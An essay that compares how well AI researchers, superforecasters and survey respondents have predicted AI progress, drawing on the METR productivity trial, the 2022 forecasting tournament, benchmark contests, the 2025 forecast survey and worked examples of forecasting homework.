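The 2022 survey makes AI researchers look too cautious, but they can also expect too much of AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of AI coding tools run in 2025 by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who supplied 246 real tasks from large software projects they already knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer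 could use AI tools.

Before the trial's results came out, machine-learning experts predicted that AI would cut programmers' time per task by 38%. Economists predicted 39%, and the programmers themselves expected 24%. Tasks instead took an estimated 19% longer with AI.

Experts in machine learning did no better here than experts in economics. Direct experience didn't help much either. After finishing the work, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They did each task either with or without AI and knew how long it had taken, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way, so doing the work didn't correct their impression.

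This result comes from one trial of 16 people, and its 95% interval runs from a 2% slowdown to a 39% slowdown. The forecasters all got the same number wrong, so the trial is one test of expert judgement rather than dozens. It also measured how much AI helped with real work, whereas the AI Impacts tasks concern what a leading lab could get a system to do. Researchers might expect AI to manage a task later than it does and still overestimate how useful it will be in somebody's job. If so, moving all their forecasts earlier wouldn't correct both errors.

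The slowdown may not have lasted. METR reported in February 2026 that programmers were probably working faster with the newer tools, but that it could no longer measure the effect reliably. Many programmers didn't want to work without AI, and some didn't submit the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers later spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studying the company as a whole. In November 2026 they concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, so the finding isn't comparable with the time a programmer takes to finish one task. It also doesn't show that the earlier forecasts were right, since those were about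 the tools of early 2025.

### Does building AI teach people to predict it?

Researchers who train AI models get plenty of feedback, but mostly on their own experiments. A researcher who changes a training method may learn within days whether it worked, and over a few years she can become very good at guessing which changes are worth trying. But this work gives her little practice at predicting when the field will reach a given level of ability, because such forecasts take years to resolve and few people record them.

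The median respondent to the 2016 survey had been in the field for six years, which is too short a time to have made a ten-year forecast as a researcher and seen how it turned out. Experts need stable patterns and prompt feedback to acquire skilled intuition, and AI researchers get almost none of that feedback on their long-range forecasts.

Grace and colleagues raised this doubt about their own survey. They answered that long-run progress in technologies such as computer hardware and solar energy has been surprisingly regular, and that AI performance has followed similar trends in some areas. Experts could use these trends, and averaging their answers would remove some individual error. This is a good reason to think that AI progress is partly predictable, but a weaker reason to ask researchers in particular. Anyone willing to collect the data can extrapolate a trend, and researchers probably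 won't do this if they have only a minute to answer.

The survey results don't show that technical knowledge is useless, though. The 2016 respondents did better than a random ordering of the tasks, and Levermore points out that no other group forecast the same tasks. The public might have done much worse.

People inside AI companies might forecast better than the surveys suggest, because they see results before anyone else. Someone testing an unreleased chatbot in the summer of 2022 could have known that several of the survey's milestones were within reach. The surveys can't rule this out, because they reach few such people. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in universities, and the latest survey's organisers think researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

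Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. This could be because company researchers have private knowledge, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company and have more to gain if it happens.

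Private results are probably most useful for short-term forecasts. A lab employee may know what the next model can do, but the model after that may not exist yet. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since become known for forecasting very rapid progress, shortened his timelines after joining OpenAI. In a comment that Alexander quotes, he says this was mostly because he had built models and thought the question through again, rather than because of what he learned on the job. This is one person's account of his own reasoning.

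Anthropic withheld the most important data from METR's published report, calling it proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Even people with full access can find the evidence hard to interpret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

A fair test would compare forecasts by company staff and outsiders on questions that can later be scored. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff also expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while only 5% of US workers expect this of their own jobs. Both groups could be right about jobs, since they do different kinds of work. The discovery question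 is the same for everyone, and it should be possible to score the forecasts in a few years if people can agree on what counts as Nobel-level.

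## Who predicts AI progress better, AI experts or practised forecasters?

AI experts and practised forecasters competed under fairly equal conditions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, domain experts and superforecasters worked on the same questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and the climate. Both groups debated their answers in writing and could win prizes for accuracy. The organisers scored the first 38 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025). The experts did clearly better on AI benchmarks, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

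### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to its full report. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* instead lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. Another 15 studied long-run risks in general, and the rest worked on biological risks, nuclear weapons or climate change.

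According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone argued and revised their forecasts again. There were 59 questions, which the institute now counts as 172, presumably because many asked about more than one date.

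The experts and superforecasters had the same amount of time but didn't necessarily put in the same effort. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One superforecaster later wrote that the debates lasted nearly three months but stopped being useful after a couple of weeks, and that 59 questions were too many for people to give each one enough attention. Neither group spent the whole summer forecasting a single benchmark.

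The experts weren't typical AI researchers either. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. Such worry might lead people to expect fast progress whatever they know about the technology. But Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, not for the next few years. This makes it less likely that worry alone explains the experts' better results on AI.

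### Four surprises in AI

Four of the resolved questions show how well the groups predicted AI progress. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (problems from school mathematics contests), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

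| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

How bad these numbers are depends on what counted as the outcome. The Olympiad question is the easiest to interpret because participants forecast the year of the first gold medal. The 2.3% is in effect the chance superforecasters gave to the medal coming as early as it did.

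For MATH and MMLU, participants gave a spread of possible scores for 2024. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that the AI experts' spread for MATH had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%, meaning that they saw only a 5% chance of a score above 95%. A spread like this gives almost no probability to any exact score, so the 21.4% in the table must refer to a range of scores. The institute's summary doesn't say where that range begins and ends, and there are two natural readings:

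- It may cover every score at least as high as the real one. A well-calibrated forecaster should be as surprised as the experts were by MATH about one time in five, and as surprised as the superforecasters were by MMLU about one time in fourteen. On this reading the experts' forecasts were a little low and the superforecasters' were much too low.
- It may be a band around the real score. If the band is narrow, 21.4% could be a good forecast, because nobody can put much probability on a narrow band.

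The last column of the table avoids this problem. If the institute used the same range for both groups, the range's width affects both probabilities, so comparing them is still fair. The experts gave two to four times as much probability to what happened as the forecasters did.

Some of the experts' advantage may have come from knowing about a recent result. In early July 2022, around the time of the tournament's first stage, a language model called Minerva had just raised the record on the MATH benchmark from about 7% to 50%. At that stage the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the 2024 score would pass 55%. Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, suggests that the superforecasters may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva. Any outsider could have found that result with a quick search. By the final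 stage the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially, but they still expected less progress than the experts did.

Discussion may have made the experts' forecasts worse on one question. In 2023, the blog Planned Obsolescence noted that both the experts and the superforecasters predicted that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A reader who looked up the details pointed out that the experts started much higher than the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts after the discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly.

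The experts' first answers look more sensible. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's figures with those of the research group Epoch, which put current spending at $60 million and expected it to grow by 34% to 91% a year. Even at 34%, spending would reach about $465 million after seven years. The superforecasters' forecasts implied growth of 6% to 11%. If the experts lowered their forecasts out of respect for the superforecasters' general record, they probably made them less accurate.

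### Why the two groups tied overall

The experts' lead disappeared over the full set of 38 questions. The institute compared superforecasters with experts who were answering questions in their own fields, and the most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart. That gap could easily be chance. If accuracy follows a bell curve, it is the difference between the 50th percentile and the 57th. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

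The overall tie is compatible with the AI results because most of the questions were not about AI. Caution made the superforecasters less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected.

| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity ($ per kg) | 7.50 | 4.50 | 3.50 |
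| CO₂ captured directly from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

Scoring rules can also hide a large difference in opinion. On the Brier scale, someone who gave the Olympiad result 8.6% would score 2 × (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 1.67, and someone who gave it 2.3% would score 2 × (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 1.91. Both are close to the worst possible score of 2, and the gap between them is 0.24. Suppose the experts had led by that much on all four AI questions. The superforecasters could still have drawn level by doing 0.03 better on each of the other 34. (The institute reports its results in standard deviations, so this only illustrates how the two findings fit together.)

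Many of the other questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Forecasts of 1% and 3% both score close to zero on these questions, so they hardly distinguish better forecasters from worse ones.

The typical individual in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. A no-change rule does very well when, as in this tournament, most of the questions are about rare events and slow-moving quantities. It would have done badly on the MATH benchmark, where the experts expected a large rise and still gave too little probability to what happened, so the tournament doesn't show that assuming no change is a good way to forecast AI.

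Combining forecasts helped far more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they didn't beat trend extrapolation.

### Earlier contests

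In 2021 the generalists had looked better than the experts. That August, Steinhardt's research group, which had created the MATH benchmark, opened a contest on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. Each question had a prize fund of $5,000. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the forecasts for June 2022 with the results:

- On MATH, the best score at the start was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the actual record was 50.3%.
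- On MMLU, they expected 57.1%, and the best system reached about 68%.
- On a video-recognition benchmark, they expected 73.0%, and progress was somewhat faster.
- On a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading changes to pictures, they expected 70.4%, and progress was somewhat slower.

The results on MATH and MMLU were both far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. The forecasters were a little unlucky with MATH, because Minerva's score came out on the day the question resolved. The site also limited how wide a spread they could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant with a strong forecasting record, thought there was a 40% chance that his MMLU forecast would have been good enough without this limit. But he was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

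Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast by Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. The group faced no such limits on its answer. It forecast the MATH score for 2026, but the score in 2022 had already reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Steinhardt thinks machine-learning researchers would probably have done worse. Nobody had recorded their forecasts, so his evidence is mostly anecdotal. In 2021 he wrote that the Hypermind forecasters' prediction of more than 50% on MATH by 2025 greatly surprised him, and he thought he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

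In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were good. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing systems would already give about 74.2%.

He then ranked everyone who had forecast these two benchmarks, putting the Metaculus crowd and himself roughly level at the top, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and the Hypermind forecasters. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so he judged its participants by how plausible their 2024 forecasts looked to Metaculus forecasters a year later. That method was shaky, and he was ranking himself, but the institute later scored the forecasts and also found that the AI experts did better than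 the superforecasters on both benchmarks.

Steinhardt attributes the experts' improvement partly to effort. The researchers who had seemed wrong in 2021 were chatting in hallways, while the experts in the tournament wrote down probabilities and had some money at stake. He adds that experts who volunteer to forecast may be better at it than those who don't. Another possibility is that everyone had learned from the MATH result. One forecast in the tournament cited Steinhardt's first contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

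Practice seems to have helped him too. He and the tournament's AI experts gave nearly the same median forecast for MATH in 2024, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. He attributes his wider range to calibration practice, since most novices make their intervals too narrow.

Private information could have affected who won these contests, but it probably didn't. A participant in both Hypermind and the tournament wrote that they skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

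### Does AI reward subject knowledge more than politics does?

Superforecasters earned the title mostly on geopolitical questions, and some critics think this record is weak evidence that they can forecast AI. An educated adult has followed wars and elections in the news for decades and has a passable idea of how they work. Few people outside the field understand language models that well. Forecasters can also use base rates for political questions, such as how often leaders of a certain kind lose power within a year, but they have no such figure for how often a technology like language models has improved this quickly.

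A chess grandmaster is obviously better than a superforecaster at finding the best move in a position. Domain expertise helps less in forecasting geopolitics. Forecasting AI lies somewhere between the two, and the dispute is largely about where.

The most relevant technical knowledge concerns scaling, the tendency of models to improve as developers make them larger and train them on more data. Steinhardt expected scaling to drive most of the gains on MMLU, and it did. Someone who knows only that AI companies have often overpromised may instead use that history as a base rate and expect another disappointment. One superforecaster in the tournament reported that many of the others reasoned this way and that he couldn't get them to look more closely. His main success was with someone who thought nobody knew how an AI could understand causes, until he pointed out existing work.

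Some evidence from Metaculus also suggests that generalists find AI hard to forecast. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI and forecasting, published an analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress. When the questions closed, the crowd's average log score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's resolved questions with numerical answers. Higher scores are better, and zero is about what chance would give. The AI questions may have been harder for experts too.

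The reply is that four benchmark questions are very little evidence. If the four results in the first table were independent, the ratios in its last column could be multiplied:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

The results on the four questions were far from independent, because language models improved quickly between 2022 and 2025 and anyone who failed to foresee this would have been wrong on all four. If the results had been independent, they would be 65 times as likely if the experts' view of AI progress was right as if the superforecasters' was. A reader who initially thought the two views equally likely would then end up 98% confident in the experts' view. If the results amount to a single surprise, the ratio is only about 3, and the same reader should be about 75% confident.

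*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in the same Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures, such as computing power and the number of publications. A reply in the discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* cites an earlier analysis of Metaculus, which found weak evidence that the crowd had expected more AI progress than occurred. The reply's writer considers MATH and MMLU more relevant than the average AI question, but not by enough to outweigh that finding.

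Benchmark forecasts can also be too high. Epoch AI's review *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing problems in real software, was 88%, but the best score at the end of the year was 81%. Forecasters who had learned to expect scores to exceed forecasts would have done worse on that question.

Technical knowledge should help most in forecasting benchmark scores. Forecasting how quickly companies adopt AI, what governments do about it or how much investors will spend also requires knowledge of business and politics, in which AI researchers aren't specialists. One critic who thinks superforecasters' opinions on AI deserve almost no weight admits to knowing of no systematic record of their forecasts on real-world effects such as revenue. Until someone collects one, the benchmark results support trusting AI experts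 more on technical progress, but not on everything to do with AI.

### Newer forecasts

Since the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute has convened experts and skilled forecasters to predict how language models might affect biological risk. It has also set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI every month. The experts and superforecasters usually give similar answers. When they disagree, the experts tend to predict more progress, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

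LEAP's experts have also underestimated progress on a benchmark. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

The experts were wrong by about three problems, which looks like a five-year error because the set was so small. A commenter pointed out that it had only 15 problems. The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two of them, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, and three different problems between them.

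In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, LEAP asked about the time horizon measured by METR. This is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. The longest horizon at 80% reliability was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, while the median superforecaster said 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. The experts' forecast implied that the horizon would double about every seven months.

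On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That model alone supplied more than four-fifths of the increase that the experts expected by December. With more than seven months of the year left, the forecasts looked too low, though they weren't yet wrong. The two groups' medians were only six minutes apart, so knowing the field made almost no difference here.

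The superforecasters no longer always expect slower progress than the experts. The median superforecaster expected an AI to manage eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability in 2028, while the median expert expected this in 2030. The superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence was also earlier, at 2047 compared with 2050. If AI can manage eight-hour tasks that reliably by 2028, the superforecasters will have been more accurate than the experts on a technical question about AI.

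## What does the homework behind an AI forecast consist of, and does it pay?

The typical participant in the 2022 tournament did worse than a simple rule that continued the current trend. Using that rule requires finding out what the trend is, which is part of the homework on a question about AI. The rest is mostly checking, such as reading the question's exact terms and making sure the starting figure is up to date.

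A survey of forecasts for 2025 gives some idea of how much the checking matters. It was run jointly by AI Digest, which publishes explanations and demonstrations of AI, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents, who could skip any question. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the outcomes and read the explanations that a few dozen people had written.

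| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value given | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, best score | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, best score | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, best score | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, best score | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, best score | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
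| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% |

RE-Bench is a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems. Scores are scaled so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems, OSWorld contains simple computer tasks, and Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions.

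On all five benchmarks, the median forecast was much closer to the actual result than an assumption of no change. On the question about public concern, assuming no change would have been far more accurate than the median forecast. Epoch AI suspects that many people gave that question little thought and chose a round number.

### Read the terms and check the starting value

Similar questions can have different rules. For RE-Bench, the organisers accepted a score that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached by making 128 attempts at each task and keeping the best, because this still cost less than paying human experts. For SWE-bench Verified, they accepted only a single attempt at each problem. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, with a reported score of 71.7%, but that score came from the best of five attempts, so it didn't count. The best qualifying score rose from 55% to 62% in December.

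Some respondents said they started their SWE-bench forecasts from 72%, ten points above the best accepted score. Others started from 55%, which was out of date within weeks. The median forecast was seven points too high. Epoch AI calls this result slightly puzzling, but the 72% starting point may partly explain it.

Rules can also change after people have forecast. The maintainers of OSWorld altered most of its tasks in July 2025. In April, OpenAI replaced the scale it used to rate the dangers of its models, and four of the survey's questions depended on that scale. Binksmith and colleagues expected the change to leave two of them without an answer. Epoch AI later counted one of the two, on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, as a "yes", and left only the one on persuasion unresolved. Forecasters could not have settled this by reading more in December, but the risk of such changes is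 a reason to avoid extreme probabilities on questions that depend on a company's own definitions.

The starting value deserves a separate search, even when the question supplies one. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%. They didn't know that the US AI Safety Institute had tested OpenAI's o1 and got 45%. The median respondent added 27 points to the figure supplied, and adding 27 points to the correct figure gives

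45% + 27% = 72%,

which is 10 points below the outcome instead of 20. People might have reasoned differently from a higher start, but on this simple assumption one search would have halved the error.

The starting value changed most for FrontierMath, where the best score was 2% until o3 reached 24%. That was already more than the median respondent had previously expected for the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but partly because it combined people who answered before the news with people who overreacted to it.

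The new starting value of 24% was not directly comparable with the final result, because OpenAI had measured it itself, while the final result came from Epoch AI's tests. Those tests tend to give lower scores, and Epoch AI's best score for o3 was 18.7%.

### Fit a trend and look for the ceiling

Continuing a trend sounds mechanical, but the forecaster has to decide what shape the trend has. When OSWorld came out in April 2024, the best score was 12.2%. By the end of the year it was 24.5%, so it had doubled in about eight months. Those two figures support at least three forecasts for the end of 2025:

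- 43%, if the score gains the same number of points every month.
- 69%, if the score keeps multiplying by the same factor every month.
- 54%, if the odds (tasks solved divided by tasks failed) keep multiplying by the same factor. This produces an S-shaped curve that flattens as it nears 100%.

The outcome was 72.6%. Constant multiplication came closest, but its curve would pass 100% about four months later, so it can't hold for long. Two data points aren't enough to choose a curve. A forecaster could look at how scores on older benchmarks rose, and technical knowledge would help too. Some respondents expected slow progress on OSWorld because language models were poor at interpreting screenshots. Epoch AI thinks this argument was overstated, because an AI can do many of the tasks without using the graphical display. Probably few people knew that at the time, though someone who had worked with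 these systems was more likely to.

The written explanations suggest that looking at past progress helped. On RE-Bench, people who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called their answer "a naive guess". Those who forecast more than 1.2 tended to argue that companies would train their models hard on this sort of problem. People who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 relied more on previous rates of improvement, and the outcome was 1.13. On Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low, Epoch AI found that some respondents hadn't extrapolated from existing scores and had mostly remarked on how hard the tasks were. But only a small minority of respondents explained their forecasts, and people who extrapolated the same benchmark often got different answers.

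A benchmark also has a highest possible score. The survey's background notes gave an estimated maximum for each of the seven RE-Bench tasks, and their average is

(1.36 + 2.53 + 1.25 + 1.81 + 2.51 + 1.80 + 1.48) / 7 ≈ 1.82.

Some people forecast more than that. They may have disagreed with the estimates, which the notes called uncertain and put nearer 2.0 for someone with unlimited time. But based on the forecasters' explanations, Epoch AI thinks it more likely that they never considered a maximum.

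The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified problems contain errors, and it has found that 87% of the problems have been solved by at least one model. A forecast that a single model would score 88% therefore required it to solve slightly more problems than all of those models combined.

Knowing a benchmark's make-up can also mislead forecasters. About a quarter of FrontierMath's problems are at undergraduate level, half at graduate level and a quarter at research level. In May 2025, Epoch AI's reviewer reasoned that the best score would clearly pass 50%, and that 75% was a reasonable forecast if models could solve most of the graduate problems. The best score was 40.7%. The median respondent was more accurate than the reviewer, who had about as much expertise on the benchmark as anyone because Epoch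 AI created it. The levels were a poor guide to which problems AI could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer without doing the full mathematics.

### Ask who will publish the result

A system's ability affects a benchmark question only if somebody tests the system and publishes the score. Many respondents expected AI companies not to publish Cybench scores, since a high score would suggest that their models were useful for cyberattacks and invite scrutiny. They were reasonable to consider this, but they gave it too much weight. The highest score came from Anthropic's own test of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had set up.

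The opposite incentive applied to SWE-bench Verified. Respondents pointed out that companies compete on it openly and Anthropic often puts it first in its announcements. They were right about the incentive, but their reasoning still led to a forecast that was too high.

The final RE-Bench score of 1.13 came from Gemini 3 Pro and covered only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if someone had tested them. The median forecast of 1.1 may therefore have been accurate for published results but too low for what AI could do.

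### Give a range and a date to revise it

Respondents could show how sure they were by adding a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Based on Epoch AI's figures, 557 of the 684 ranges given for the five benchmarks did contain it, or 81%. That looks like excellent calibration, but five outcomes aren't many, and well under half of respondents gave a usable range. Those who did may have been more careful than the rest. Coverage was worst on revenue, at 58%.

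The survey closed in January, so nobody could revise an official forecast, but people who kept their own forecasts had good reasons to revisit them by spring. In May, Binksmith and colleagues reported that OpenAI's models had reached the "medium" level for both cybersecurity and autonomy. The median respondent had put the chance of this happening by December at 60% for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy. OpenAI had also written that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, while the median forecast was only a 30% chance of that risk category reaching "high".

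Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey and made new forecasts in January 2026. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she predicted that the longest time horizon at 50% reliability that METR reported by the end of December would be 24 hours. By early March, she thought that was clearly too low.

In August, after news that AI had proved a string of new theorems, she reviewed ten of her other predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI was well ahead of her expectations in mathematics but roughly on schedule in video and practical organising, and she judged that milestones overall were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Someone who revised their forecasts based on mathematics alone would have overreacted. Reviewing forecasts on a set date is safer than waiting for a startling headline, because progress that is on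 schedule rarely makes the news.

### The revenue question, worked through

The survey's largest error was on a question that needed no knowledge of machine learning. The organisers asked for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They supplied recent figures of $3.6 billion for OpenAI, $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI, or $4.7 billion in all. The OpenAI figure dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, roughly $6.4 billion in total.

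The median forecast of $16 billion implied growth of

16 / 4.7 ≈ 3.4 times.

Applied to the better starting value, the same growth gives

6.4 × 3.4 ≈ $21.8 billion.

The outcome was $30.4 billion. The original forecast was $14.4 billion too low, and the corrected one would have been $8.6 billion too low. An up-to-date starting value would have removed about 40% of the error.

The other 60% came from underestimating growth. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, but many of those who explained their answers expected it to double or triple. Epoch AI considered whether forecasters had confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but of 33 written explanations, nine clearly referred to the annualised figure and only two to the yearly total. The rest were too vague to tell.

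More homework could have reduced this part of the error as well. The organisers had also told respondents that OpenAI projected $11.6 billion in revenue for the whole of 2025. If a company's revenue rises through the year, its December rate must be higher than its average rate. Suppose OpenAI's annualised revenue rose in a straight line. Then

(start + finish) / 2 = 11.6.

Starting from $5.5 billion gives a finish of $17.7 billion, and starting from the outdated $3.6 billion gives $19.6 billion. Either way, OpenAI alone would have passed the $16 billion that the median respondent expected from all three companies if it had met its own projection. OpenAI's actual figure was about $20 billion, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

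That leaves about $10 billion for Anthropic and xAI, which had started the year with around $1 billion between them. This is tenfold growth in a year, and the survey's notes showed nearly the same growth at Anthropic, which had gone from $100 million to about $1 billion in the previous fifteen months. Multiplying the three-company total by one growth rate hid that a small part of it was growing much faster than the rest.

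It is easy to find the calculation that gives the right answer once the answer is known. A cautious forecaster might have dismissed OpenAI's projection as a sales pitch, and in another year that would have been wise. Using an outdated starting value was a clearer mistake, because correcting it required no judgement about the future.

Cotra forecast about $17 billion and at first blamed a misreading, because she had taken the question to mean total revenue for the year. She then realised that she must have multiplied the supplied starting value by a growth rate. If so, her error came from that value, which was outdated, and not from the misreading. She was also too optimistic on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3. She still finished third.

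### Who took part, and who did best?

AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and they were neither a cross-section of AI researchers nor a group of practised generalist forecasters. About 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but only about 15% of all respondents had more than five years of it. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

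Binksmith and colleagues asked about years of experience partly to find out whether experts or non-experts would forecast 2025 better. They charted forecasts by level of experience, but Epoch AI's review of the results compares accuracy only between people who expected HLMI by 2030 and people who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better on the benchmarks, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The background questions didn't cover time spent. The survey therefore can't separate the effects of expertise and effort, and the evidence that each step of homework helps comes from worked examples and a few dozen written explanations.

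The organisers know who had AI experience and who wrote an explanation, and they have everyone's scores. They could compare novices who explained their reasoning with experienced people who didn't, which would be a crude test but better than none.

People who forecast AI for a living did well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the organisation's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413 on the leaderboard. If ranks were random, the chance of all three finishing in the top 41 would be about one in a thousand. Their organisation helped write the questions, which gave them an advantage, and the ranks cover only staff who chose to give their names. They also know a great deal about AI and practise forecasting it daily, so their ranks don't show how much each helped.

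Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, was the staff member in 41st place. He ranked 8th among the 138 people who answered before the o3 announcement. He did worst on the RE-Bench question, where he expected faster progress than occurred.

### A scenario from 2021

Kokotajlo owes much of his reputation to *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, he described how AI might progress year by year. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and graded them.

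| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The original table's totals for the last two columns are each one too low.)

This is an impressive record for a story that Kokotajlo never meant as a list of firm predictions. He foresaw chatbots that people would pay for, models that write notes to themselves before answering, and AI agents that carry out long tasks. The grades are rough, however, because the reader spent only about an hour on all 35 predictions, and some were as vague as "the hype is building".

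Graders also disagree. The reader was especially impressed by the prediction that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024. Collier (2026), who interviewed Kokotajlo for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, lists it among the failures because companies did train some bigger models that year.

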